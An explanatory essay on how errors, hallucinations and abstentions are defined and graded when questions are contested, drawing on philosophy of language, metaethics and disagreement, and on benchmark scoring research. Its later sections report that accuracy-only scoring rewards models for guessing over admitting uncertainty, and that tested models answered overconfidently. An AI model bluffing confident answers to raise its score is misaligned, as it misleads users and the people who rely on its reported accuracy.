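# What Counts as an Error When Questions Are Contested, Underspecified or Value-Laden

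## What do "error", "hallucination" and "abstention" mean?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train and test their models largely by marking answers right or wrong. This works well for "What is the capital of France?", but many questions have no single agreed answer. The asker may have left out a detail, experts may disagree, or the answer may depend on what people value. Someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake on such questions, because the marks affect published test scores and training, and training shapes the answers users get from the next model.

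### From question to score

Marking a response requires a question, an answer key and a grader. The answer key is the reference answer, whatever its source. The grader is the person, program or model that compares the response with the key, or with a rubric (a list of what a good response should contain). The grader is often a language model. In *AbstentionBench*, a test of whether models abstain when they should, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model the question, the reference answers and the response, and instructed it to output either "correct" or "incorrect". They used this grader only on questions that had a reference answer, and excluded cases where it output anything else.

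Marks in a test are added up into a score and leave the model unchanged, whereas marks in training are used to change it. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they adjust the model to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically comes next. People say which of two responses they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and the first model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In a more recent method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response against an answer key, such as the final number in a maths problem, and rewards matches.

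A model gets credit when its answer resembles an example, is predicted to win approval, or matches an answer key. These criteria usually track the truth well enough. But if the key is wrong or the question has no agreed answer, the procedure still produces a score.

"Error" is the broadest of the three terms and covers any invalid response. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide all plausible strings of text into two non-overlapping sets, valid strings and errors. They count "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as an error and "I don't know Zdan's birthday" as valid. They prove that a model fitted to ordinary text will generate errors at a rate at least roughly double the rate at which it would misclassify strings as valid or invalid. The proof takes the division as given, which makes it very general but no help in deciding which strings should count as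 errors. A birth certificate settles whether an answer about a birthday is correct, but there is no equally uncontroversial way to decide which answers to "Is eating meat wrong?" are errors.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A misspelled greeting is also an error, but it is not a hallucination because it contains no false statement.

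The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without any external stimulus. The term remains in use for models, although *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports the objection that a model is indifferent to truth rather than misperceiving anything.

A bigger difficulty is that "false or unsupported" joins two separate faults. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the older use to machine translation, where researchers in 2019 applied the word to translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji and colleagues, 2022) still described such output as "nonsensical, or unfaithful to the provided source input". As models improved and people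 began asking them questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover false claims about the world as well. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the supplied context.

The same sentence can pass one standard and fail the other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is correct about the world but is a hallucination when judged against the passage. The distinction is useful for contested questions because a grader can check whether a summary of an essay against meat-eating matches the essay's argument without taking a view on whether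 eating meat is wrong.

Even faithfulness, the easier of the two, is hard to define. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Van Deemter (2024) considered a very simple task, in which a program turns a few facts about a restaurant (Italian food, low prices) into a sentence. He compared three published schemes for classifying the program's mistakes. "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" is a hallucination under the first scheme, an "extrinsic" hallucination (the source neither supports nor contradicts it) under the second and a word error under the third. "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" is a hallucination plus an omission under the first scheme and an "intrinsic" hallucination (it contradicts the source) under the second, but has no clear place in the third. The first scheme also classifies "x is a veggie restaurant" the same way as the Norwegian sentence, although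 an Italian restaurant might be vegetarian and the Norwegian sentence contradicts the data.

Van Deemter's repair is to ask whether the output follows logically from the input, and whether the input follows from the output. If both hold, the two match. If only the first holds, the output is too weak, because it has left something out. If only the second holds, it is too strong, because it has added something. If neither holds, the two are either independent or contradictory. Van Deemter acknowledges that this test covers little. It can be unclear whether one statement follows from another, such as "It's a warm day" from a reading above 22 degrees. In a pilot study on advertisements, he and his colleagues encouraged annotators to overlook phrases like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a dissatisfied customer could hardly prove them false in court. The full analysis also applies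 only when the task is to express everything in the input. A chatbot answering an open question has no such input, so the grader has to judge whether the answer is objectively true, and van Deemter asks "who is to say what is objectively true" in a political essay.

Ordinary statements can be hard to classify too. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, describes a basketball report that names the leading scorer for the Grizzlies and then says that Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would count this as a hallucination because it leads readers to a false belief, even though every word is true. He also asks whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close", and reports that readers disagreed over a sentence about a team's "frontcourt" because some took the word to cover two players and others three. He objects to treating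 all hallucinations as equally serious, because a medical summary that falsely says the patient vomited could change the treatment, while one that falsely says the patient's wife vomited probably would not.

Researchers also differ over whether a hallucination has to be confident. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, say it does, because a hedge warns readers that a claim may be wrong, and without one they have no reason to check. They reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things, depending on whether they count hedged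 errors.

Liu and colleagues suggest that anyone who builds a test should state the "reference world" against which it judges claims, what part of that world the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown. A response contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false, and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. Stating these choices is good practice, and the "unknown" verdict is especially valuable for contested questions. But the method doesn't resolve the underlying disagreement, because a test-maker who adopts one health agency's guideline as the reference world for questions about alcohol has already decided which experts are right.

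### Abstention

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, such as by saying "I don't know" or stating what is missing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that no model will ever reach 100% accuracy, because some real-world questions are unanswerable, but that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain. This depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

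Researchers use "abstention" more broadly than most people do. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) include refuting the question, answering cautiously with a disclaimer, and presenting several perspectives without preferring any. They write that the reason to abstain may lie in the question, the model's low confidence or human values, and that a system should abstain when a user asks for its personal opinions. Kirichenko and colleagues also count caveats and partial answers. By these definitions, an even-handed essay on the ethics of meat is an abstention, even if ten of its fifty factual claims are wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues told the grader that detected abstentions to disregard accuracy, so a response classed as an abstention may still contain errors. Abstaining can also be a mistake, as when a model answers "I don't know" to the question about France.

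### Five kinds of question without one agreed answer

- An unknown question has an answer that nobody possesses, at least for now. "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" is one.
- An underspecified question depends on a detail or a meaning that the asker has not given. "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" has no answer until someone picks a watermelon.
- Some questions rest on a false premise, as in "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?"
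- A question is disputed on the evidence when informed people have looked at the same studies or documents and still disagree about the facts.
- A value-laden question depends at least partly on what is good, right or worth more.

"Contested" is the wider term for any question on which informed people disagree, over facts or values, after considering the same evidence.

Existing datasets classify these questions differently. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) collected 3,437 questions without definite answers from paid online workers and sorted them into six categories, from which the stock and watermelon examples come. Their "controversial" category consists of subjective questions whose answers vary from person to person, such as "How do you describe happiness?", so a dispute between epidemiologists has no obvious category. *Do Large Language Models Know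 What They Don't Know?* (2023) does separate "No Scientific Consensus" from "Completely Subjective". Kirichenko and colleagues put everything without a "commonly agreed-upon answer" under one heading, which covers both questions nobody can answer and questions to which experts give rival answers. The difference matters for marking because a confident answer is unsupported if nobody knows the answer, but may be what half the specialists would say if the question is disputed.

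An unanswered question can also become an answered one. *UQ* (2025), a collection of unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, notes that some may be unsolved only because they have received little attention. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, had received plenty of attention and was a standard example of an unknown until November 2026, when a proof made with AI settled it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the announcement by the community around Lean, a program for checking proofs, that it has "full confidence" in the result. A grader using an answer key from October 2026 would mark the correct answer as an error.

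And one question can be of several kinds at once, as some of the following examples are. They recur in later sections.

### Four running examples

The first example comes from Kirichenko and colleagues: "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The owner has not stated the dog's weight. "Give her 5 mg" is plainly wrong, because 5 mg is the dose per kilogram, not the whole dose. "Give her 50 mg" is harder to grade. It would be correct for a 10 kg dog, but nothing in the question indicates that she weighs 10 kg. "Multiply her weight in kilograms by five" is true and useful, but one grader might accept it as a full answer and another might count it as an abstention.

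The second is an old puzzle from psychology, which Kim and colleagues cite: how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark? People readily say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Moses took two of each" is wrong. A bare "two" probably gives the asker the number they wanted but leaves the slip uncorrected. "None" is literally true but could mislead in the way Reiter describes. "It was Noah, and he took two" looks like the best reply, but definitions differ on whether it is an abstention. The grader used by Kirichenko and colleagues would count it as one because it corrects the premise, while Wen and colleagues exclude replies that reframe the question. The reference world matters here too, because the ark belongs to a story, and in that story God tells Noah to take seven pairs of some animals (Genesis 7:2).

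Some answers to the question "Does moderate drinking harm health?" are clearly wrong, such as one that denies any link between alcohol and disease at any dose. But researchers disagree about the effects of small amounts, so an answer key that accepts only "yes" or only "no" favors one side of the dispute. The question is also underspecified, because "moderate" has no fixed meaning and "health" could refer to cancer, the heart or length of life. It even involves a value judgment, since people who agree on the size of a small risk may disagree about whether to call it "harm".

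The last example is whether eating meat is wrong. The plainly wrong answers are those that contain false claims, such as "No, because pigs cannot feel pain" or "Yes, and every major religion forbids it". A grader can mark those claims wrong without judging the conclusion. The conclusion is harder to grade, because two people may accept all the same facts about animals, farming and nutrition and still give opposite answers. If the answer key contains one of those answers, the grader will mark the other person wrong.

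## Can an answer be wrong when there is no agreed truth?

Two people can agree on every fact about farming and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat. Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether one of them must be mistaken, and their answers affect what a grader can call an error. Some disputes come from the wording of a question, others from the nature of moral claims, and others from a lack of evidence to settle a matter of fact.

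### When the words misfire

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, discussed the sentence "the King of France is bald" at a time when France had no king. He called it "plainly false". By his analysis, the sentence means that exactly one person is now King of France and that this person is bald. The first part is false, so the whole sentence is false. Its denial, "the King of France is not bald", is false if it means that France has a king who is not bald, and true if it means only that France has no bald king.

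P. F. Strawson rejected this in "On Referring" (1950). He thought that a speaker who calls the King of France bald presupposes that there is a king but does not assert it. According to Cohen's *Strawson* (2008), Russell held that the statement is false if there is no king, while Strawson held that it is neither true nor false, because the speaker has failed to describe anybody.

Russell was unimpressed and, according to Tensmeyer's *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* (2012), thought the dispute was largely about how to use the word "false". Intuitions don't settle the dispute either. PhilPapers' *Presuppositional Account of Descriptions* notes that many people find Strawson's view plausible for "The King of France is bald" but much less so for "The King of France is sitting in that chair", which seems false if the chair is empty.

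Suppose a model writes, "The animals that Moses took on the ark went in pairs." Russell would call this false and Strawson would call it neither true nor false, so on either view a grader should not mark it correct. They differ more over "The animals that Moses took on the ark did not go in pairs", which Russell could accept on one reading but Strawson could not. Both would accept "Moses took no animals". Liu and colleagues recommend the verdict "unknown" for claims that the reference world does not settle, but that verdict would be wrong here because no further information about Moses could supply an answer.

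Vague words cause a different problem. Someone who has one glass of wine a week is a moderate drinker and someone who has two bottles a day is not, but no single sip seems to mark the boundary. Timothy Williamson has argued that there is a sharp boundary but we cannot know where it is. If he is right, one of two people who disagree about a borderline drinker is mistaken. Kit Fine proposed that a vague sentence is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. On that view, neither "she drinks moderately" nor its denial is true of a borderline drinker. A test-maker can avoid the issue by stipulating that "moderate" means at most one drink a day, but a model that was not told this definition does not make a factual mistake by using another.

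People sometimes reject a stipulated definition because they care too much about who gets to use the word. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) contrasts two disputes about a picture. If one critic says it is painted in oils and another says tempera, they agree on what the words mean and can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may know everything about the paint and still disagree about what counts as art. Gallie argued that disputes of the second kind can be genuine, sustained by "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" even though no argument will end them.

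Gallie's model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no points or judges, and the champion is whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, and others in height or spin. Each has supporters who regard it as the true champion. Every team learned by imitating the same admired predecessors, but each values a different feature of how those predecessors played. He thought that no general principle could decide which team had done best.

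He set out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It expresses approval of some achievement.
2. The achievement is complex.
3. People can reasonably rank its parts in different orders of importance.
4. Its standards can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word.
6. All sides trace their use to a shared exemplar, such as the admired predecessors in the game.
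7. It is at least plausible that their competition helps to sustain or improve the original achievement.

Gallie added the last two conditions to answer the objection that the parties may be using one word for different things. If the speed team only wants to bowl fast and the direction team only wants to bowl straight, they have nothing to argue about.

Democracy was one of Gallie's real examples. People may take it to mean primarily that a majority can choose and remove governments, that all citizens have an equal chance of political leadership, or that citizens take a continuous part in political life. Suppose a country has a great deal of local participation but no competitive elections, and the answer key for "Is this country a democracy?" is "no". On Gallie's account, the grader has no neutral ground for calling "yes" a misuse of the word. The grader could still mark an answer wrong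 if it said the country holds competitive elections.

I would not apply Gallie's idea to every heated argument. Critics have questioned whether any concept meets all of his conditions, and Gallie himself was unsure whether competition over "democracy" improves anything or only increases conflict. He also set the central concepts of ethics apart, because their everyday use appears to be universally acknowledged, so the meat question needs separate treatment.

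### What kind of claim is "eating meat is wrong"?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, either the people who say that eating meat is wrong or the people who deny it are mistaken, just as people can be mistaken about the age of a fossil. A grader could then, in principle, mark a moral conclusion wrong, but would still need a way to tell which conclusions are wrong. A later section discusses how one might judge such answers in practice.

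J. L. Mackie's error theory, set out in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), accepts the realist view that calling an act wrong means claiming that it breaks an objective requirement, but holds that no such requirements exist. Mackie argued that differences in ways of life explain why moral codes vary between societies better than differences in how well people perceive moral facts. He also thought that objective values would be very strange, unlike anything else we know of, because merely recognising one would have to give a person a reason to act. His theory makes "eating meat is wrong" false. "Eating meat is not wrong" is then true if it means only that no objective requirement forbids it, but false if it means that some objective standard permits it, much as Russell found two readings of "the present King of France is not bald". A grader who applied the theory strictly would also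 have to mark "torturing children for fun is wrong" as false, so the theory is useless as a scoring rule even if Mackie was right.

Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe moral facts. In A. J. Ayer's early, blunt version, a person who says that eating meat is wrong voices disapproval and says nothing true or false. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard developed subtler versions. For Gibbard, calling an act wrong is, roughly, accepting norms under which it is appropriate for the person who does it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. Blackburn tried to show that expressivists can still speak of moral truth and moral mistakes. On his view, an expressivist can mark "eating meat is fine" as an error, but doing so takes a moral stand.

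Relativists say that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a standard, such as a person's values or a society's code. This view is attractive because it means both parties to a dispute might be right, but if they are, it is hard to explain what they disagree about.

### Can two people disagree without either being at fault?

Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He imagines Olivia, who thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity, who thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully. Most people would say that neither is at fault. A short argument seems to prove that one of them must be:

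1. Olivia believes that Matisse is better, and Felicity believes that he is not.
2. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
3. If Matisse is not better, Olivia believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. So one of them has made a mistake.

The argument works for any topic, so it appears to rule out faultless disagreement. Realists can accept that result, but Kölbel objects that they then have trouble explaining why we treat a dispute about whether sardines are tasty so differently from one about how many people are in a room.

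One response is that Olivia means only "I prefer Matisse" and Felicity means "I don't". Both can then be right, but they no longer disagree. Kölbel has another objection. Suppose someone thinks on Monday that Matisse is better, but changes their mind by Wednesday after studying more paintings. They will say that their Monday opinion was false, although they did prefer Matisse on Monday. That would make no sense if "Matisse is better" meant only "I prefer Matisse".

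Expressivists don't easily escape the argument either. Kölbel notes that Ayer denied that people can really dispute questions of value, which again removes the disagreement. Blackburn wanted moral claims to obey ordinary logic, and Kölbel shows how to rebuild the argument for such claims without the word "true".

His own solution is to change step 4 to say that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true *from one's own perspective*. It may be true from Olivia's perspective that Matisse is better, and false from Felicity's, in which case neither has broken the rule. But everyone's perspective has to agree on the number of chairs in a room, so if two people disagree about that, at least one of them is wrong. A person can still be mistaken about taste, as a man may well be if he ranks two film stars by beauty after forgetting what one of them looked like.

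Kölbel lists moral value as a candidate for faultless disagreement but mostly discusses taste, where he finds the intuition strongest. This matters for the meat question because people who think eating meat is wrong usually think meat-eaters are mistaken, whereas people who dislike sardines rarely think that about people who love them.

The main objection to relativism is that it, too, fails to explain how people disagree about taste. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, takes this objection seriously although he defends a form of relativism. He says that if "apples are delicious" just meant "apples taste good to me", two people who argued about it would disagree no more than one who says "My name is John" and another who says "My name is not John." Relativists reply that one person accepts the very claim that the other rejects, but MacFarlane shows that this isn't enough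 for disagreement. If "Joe is sitting" is a single claim that can be true at one time and false at another, a person who accepts it at 2 p.m. doesn't disagree with a person who rejects it at 3 p.m., because Joe may have stood up. In the same way, if each person's opinion of apples only has to fit that person's own taste, the two opinions are compatible.

He therefore makes accuracy depend on the taste of whoever is assessing the opinions. Abe says apples are delicious and Ben denies it. Anyone who assesses both opinions has to use a single standard of taste, and by that standard the opinions cannot both be accurate. Abe and Ben will each judge himself right and the other wrong.

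This restores a disagreement but makes "faultless" harder to define. The word can mean that both people had good grounds, that both followed the rules for making such claims, or that what both believe is true. Only the last meaning is unworkable, because nobody can coherently say "I disagree with you, but what you believe is true."

*Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* raises the remaining worry that faultless disagreement, unlike ordinary disagreement, never gives either party a reason to change their mind. MacFarlane suggests that we argue about such things to make our tastes and senses of humor more alike. That is believable for jokes, but it makes moral argument look more like recruitment than inquiry, a view that many people on both sides of the meat dispute would reject.

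MacFarlane's version of relativism, extended to morals, allows a moral answer to be marked wrong, though relativism is often taken as a reason never to do so. A grader who disapproves of eating meat could accurately mark "it's fine" as wrong, and a grader who approves could accurately mark it as right. This is a problem because the score would depend on the grader's values as well as on the model's answer, and readers couldn't see this from a published accuracy figure.

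### When somebody is wrong but nobody can tell who

People also call a disagreement faultless when one side reached a false belief sensibly. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends an account in which one party believes something false but both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* makes a similar case for ethics, so even a moral realist can say that both sides of the meat dispute are blameless. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a flawless method could lead to a false belief, and thinks that a careful person would have withheld judgment. But good evidence is often misleading, as when a reliable test gives a patient a false positive.

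Questions on which nobody is wrong need different treatment from questions on which somebody is wrong but we cannot tell who. If two epidemiologists disagree about whether one drink a day shortens the average life, at most one of them is right, and a better study might show which. An answer key that matches one of their views might be correct by luck. But if Olivia and Felicity are both right, no study will ever show that "Matisse" is the only correct answer.

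To work out what the epidemiologists should believe in the meantime, philosophers usually start with "epistemic peers", people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, quote a case from David Christensen in which five friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45.

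Suppose that each of the two gets such sums right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. In 100 dinners, we would expect both to be right in 81, only the first in 9, only the second in 9, and neither in 1. They can disagree only in the 19 dinners where at least one of them is wrong. So once they find that they disagree, each has just under a 50% chance of being right, however sure she felt before.

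Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, generalises this into the equal weight view, that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. He argues that otherwise you could count up your disagreements with a peer, assume that she made most of the mistakes, and conclude that you were the better judge, which is absurd.

Kelly (2010) opposes the equal weight view, though he describes a case that suits it well. Two people watch a close horse race from the same spot and see different horses win, and both should suspend judgment. His objection is easier to see when there is a body of evidence to weigh. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% probability that a drug works. One scientist weighs it correctly and says 20%, while the other makes a mistake and says 80%. If they average their estimates, both end up at 50%, and the quality of the first scientist's reasoning is ignored.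 *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* describes Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, in which the original evidence still counts and one peer may be entitled to give his own opinion extra weight. The obvious reply is that the scientist who made the mistake also feels entitled to do this.

The meaning of equal weight is also unclear. Jehle and Fitelson found that several natural ways of making it precise are untenable. Plain averaging, for example, can imply a connection between two risks that every expert considers independent. Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance that a drug damages the heart and a 20% chance that it damages the liver, another gives 80% for each, and both consider the two risks independent. The first expert then puts the chance of both at 4% and the second at 64%. Averaging gives 50% for each risk and 34% for both, but if the risks were independent, the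 chance of both would be 25%.

Elga denies that the equal weight view would force us to suspend judgment on nearly everything interesting, partly because a person can be your peer in arithmetic without being your peer on euthanasia. That is reasonable up to a point, but it lets each side of a moral dispute disqualify the other as a peer for holding views it considers wrong.

A grader who penalises overconfidence has to take some position here. Under the equal weight view, a model that is 95% sure of one side of an evenly divided expert dispute is overconfident, even if that side later wins. Kelly could defend the confidence if the evidence was strong enough. On either view, an answer that ignored the other experts would be unjustified. The later section on disputed science covers how to tell whether experts are evenly divided.

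### How the cost of a mistake affects a factual answer

Values can affect whether a hypothesis should be accepted even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that scientists never have complete proof, so they must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis. He thought this should depend on how bad a mistake would be, so we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

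Suppose two health officials agree that there is a 20% chance that one drink a day is harmful. The first thinks that failing to warn people of a real harm is ten times as bad as warning them needlessly. She should warn people whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, so she issues a warning. The second thinks needless warnings are ten times as bad, perhaps because people stop listening to them. His threshold is 10 in 11, or about 91%, so he doesn't issue one.

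Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists could leave such decisions to others and just report probabilities. This is good advice for a chatbot, up to a point, because "There is about a 20% chance of harm" is easier to mark fairly than "yes" or "no". But Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, and Heather Douglas found the same problem at an earlier stage, when scientists classify their data. "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) discusses slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of cancers. Calling borderline slides cancerous risks overstating the danger, while calling them benign risks missing it.

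Whether dioxin is harmful is still a question of fact, not taste. Rudner and Douglas were writing about when to accept a claim, and a claim can be false no matter how good the reasons for accepting it are.

### When the law has no single answer

Lawyers regularly face questions that their sources may not settle. In *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga studied three overlapping biodiversity treaties: the Convention on Biological Diversity, its Nagoya Protocol, and an agreement on marine life beyond national jurisdiction. They imagine researchers who use an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge to collect marine genetic material both in a coastal state's waters and in the neighboring high seas. A company later uses the data to develop a product.

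Some questions about this case have clear answers. Parties to the high-seas agreement must ensure that its information-sharing body is notified before material is collected on the high seas. It is less clear whether the community is owed a share of the benefits. The Nagoya Protocol requires benefit-sharing for traditional knowledge but does not cover material from the high seas, and the high-seas agreement leaves its relationship to the protocol unresolved. Nanda and colleagues argue that this gap is in the law itself, so training a model on more data could not close it. They want systems to give a definite answer where the treaties agree, set out the competing obligations where they conflict, and indicate when the search may have missed something.

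The last of these matters because an incomplete search can look like a gap in the law. Four language models searched 377 treaty provisions to answer 15 questions. About 77% of the provisions the best model retrieved were relevant, but it found only 53% of the relevant ones. The experiment tested only retrieval, so it doesn't show that the models could recognise a real conflict.

Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard legal cases nearly always have a right answer, which a judge finds by working out which principles best justify the law as a whole. If he is right, "the law does not settle this" is itself a legal claim that can be disputed. When that claim is correct, a grader should treat it as a definite answer about what the law requires, not as an abstention.

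### Errors that every position recognises

Whatever one thinks about moral truth, peers or treaties, a response to a contested question can still contain ordinary mistakes:

- It may rest on a false factual premise, as "No, because pigs cannot feel pain" does.
- Its conclusion may not follow. "Cruelty is wrong, and some farms are not cruel, so eating meat from those farms is not wrong" is invalid, because something can be wrong for reasons other than cruelty. Ayer's blunt expressivism has trouble explaining why, since it gives moral claims no logical relations, and this is a large part of why later expressivists worked to recover them.
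- It may contradict itself, for instance by saying that it is always wrong to kill an animal for food and then that fishing for one's dinner is harmless fun and perfectly acceptable. Even a relativist can object, because both claims come from the same perspective.
- It may misreport what people believe. A model that says Mackie thought morality was objective has made a mistake about Mackie, and one that says all philosophers agree about eating meat has made a mistake about philosophers.

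## How do hallucination tests and training decide what is wrong?

People who build hallucination tests decide which responses count as errors when they choose the questions, answer key and scoring rule, so they rarely need a theory of truth.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that hallucinations begin when a model first learns from text and persist because of how people score tests. The article, which appeared in *Nature*, is the journal version of the preprint discussed in the opening section. Its theorem that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it reads in full:

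err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here "err" is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses. err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "is it valid?" test, in which half the examples are real valid text and half are random errors. The model counts as answering "valid" whenever it gives a response a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary training on text keeps small.

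Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and the probability of every date, including the right one, falls below it. The model therefore fails on the half of the test that consists of the true date, which makes err_iiv one half. Since δ is zero here, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This is close to the expected result, since a model that has to name a date at random will be wrong 364 times in 365.

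Models rarely hallucinate about capital cities, because training text repeats them constantly. They hallucinate more often about facts that appear only once, such as a birthday mentioned in a single obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has just been trained on that text to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

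Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests discourage this. Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing gives the higher average score however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined score this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies out of ten. Its rubric suggests 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a bluff may still score higher than "I don't know".

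On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

### How large should the penalty be?

The usual remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model that has a probability p of being correct can expect to score

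p − (1 − p) × L

if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A test-maker who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t should therefore set L = t/(1 − t).

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% confident averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. One that is 70% confident averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints this penalty as 2, which would lower the threshold to 67% and mean that a model that is 70% confident should answer.

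Choosing t is a value judgment of the sort Rudner described. The health official in the last section whose threshold was 10 in 11 was in effect applying a penalty of 10. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. They propose that test-makers pick a threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and state it in the question, as many exams for people do. They call this an open rubric.

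### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to test whether stating the scoring rule changes which methods look good. They compared each model's answers with and without a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they do not. The table gives average points per question without and with the method.

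| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

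The method lowers every model's score in the first column, which shows ordinary accuracy, so a team that cared about that figure would drop the method. When the rule is stated, the method improves every model's score. However, the small gains in the second column are not evidence about abstaining. With no penalty, the instructions tell the model always to answer, so the experimenters replaced the agreement check with a prompt that picks the better of two answers.

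Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to make its best guess raised its accuracy by nine points, which suggests that its ordinary score was low partly because of caution. But all four models were overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, their ordinary answers scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

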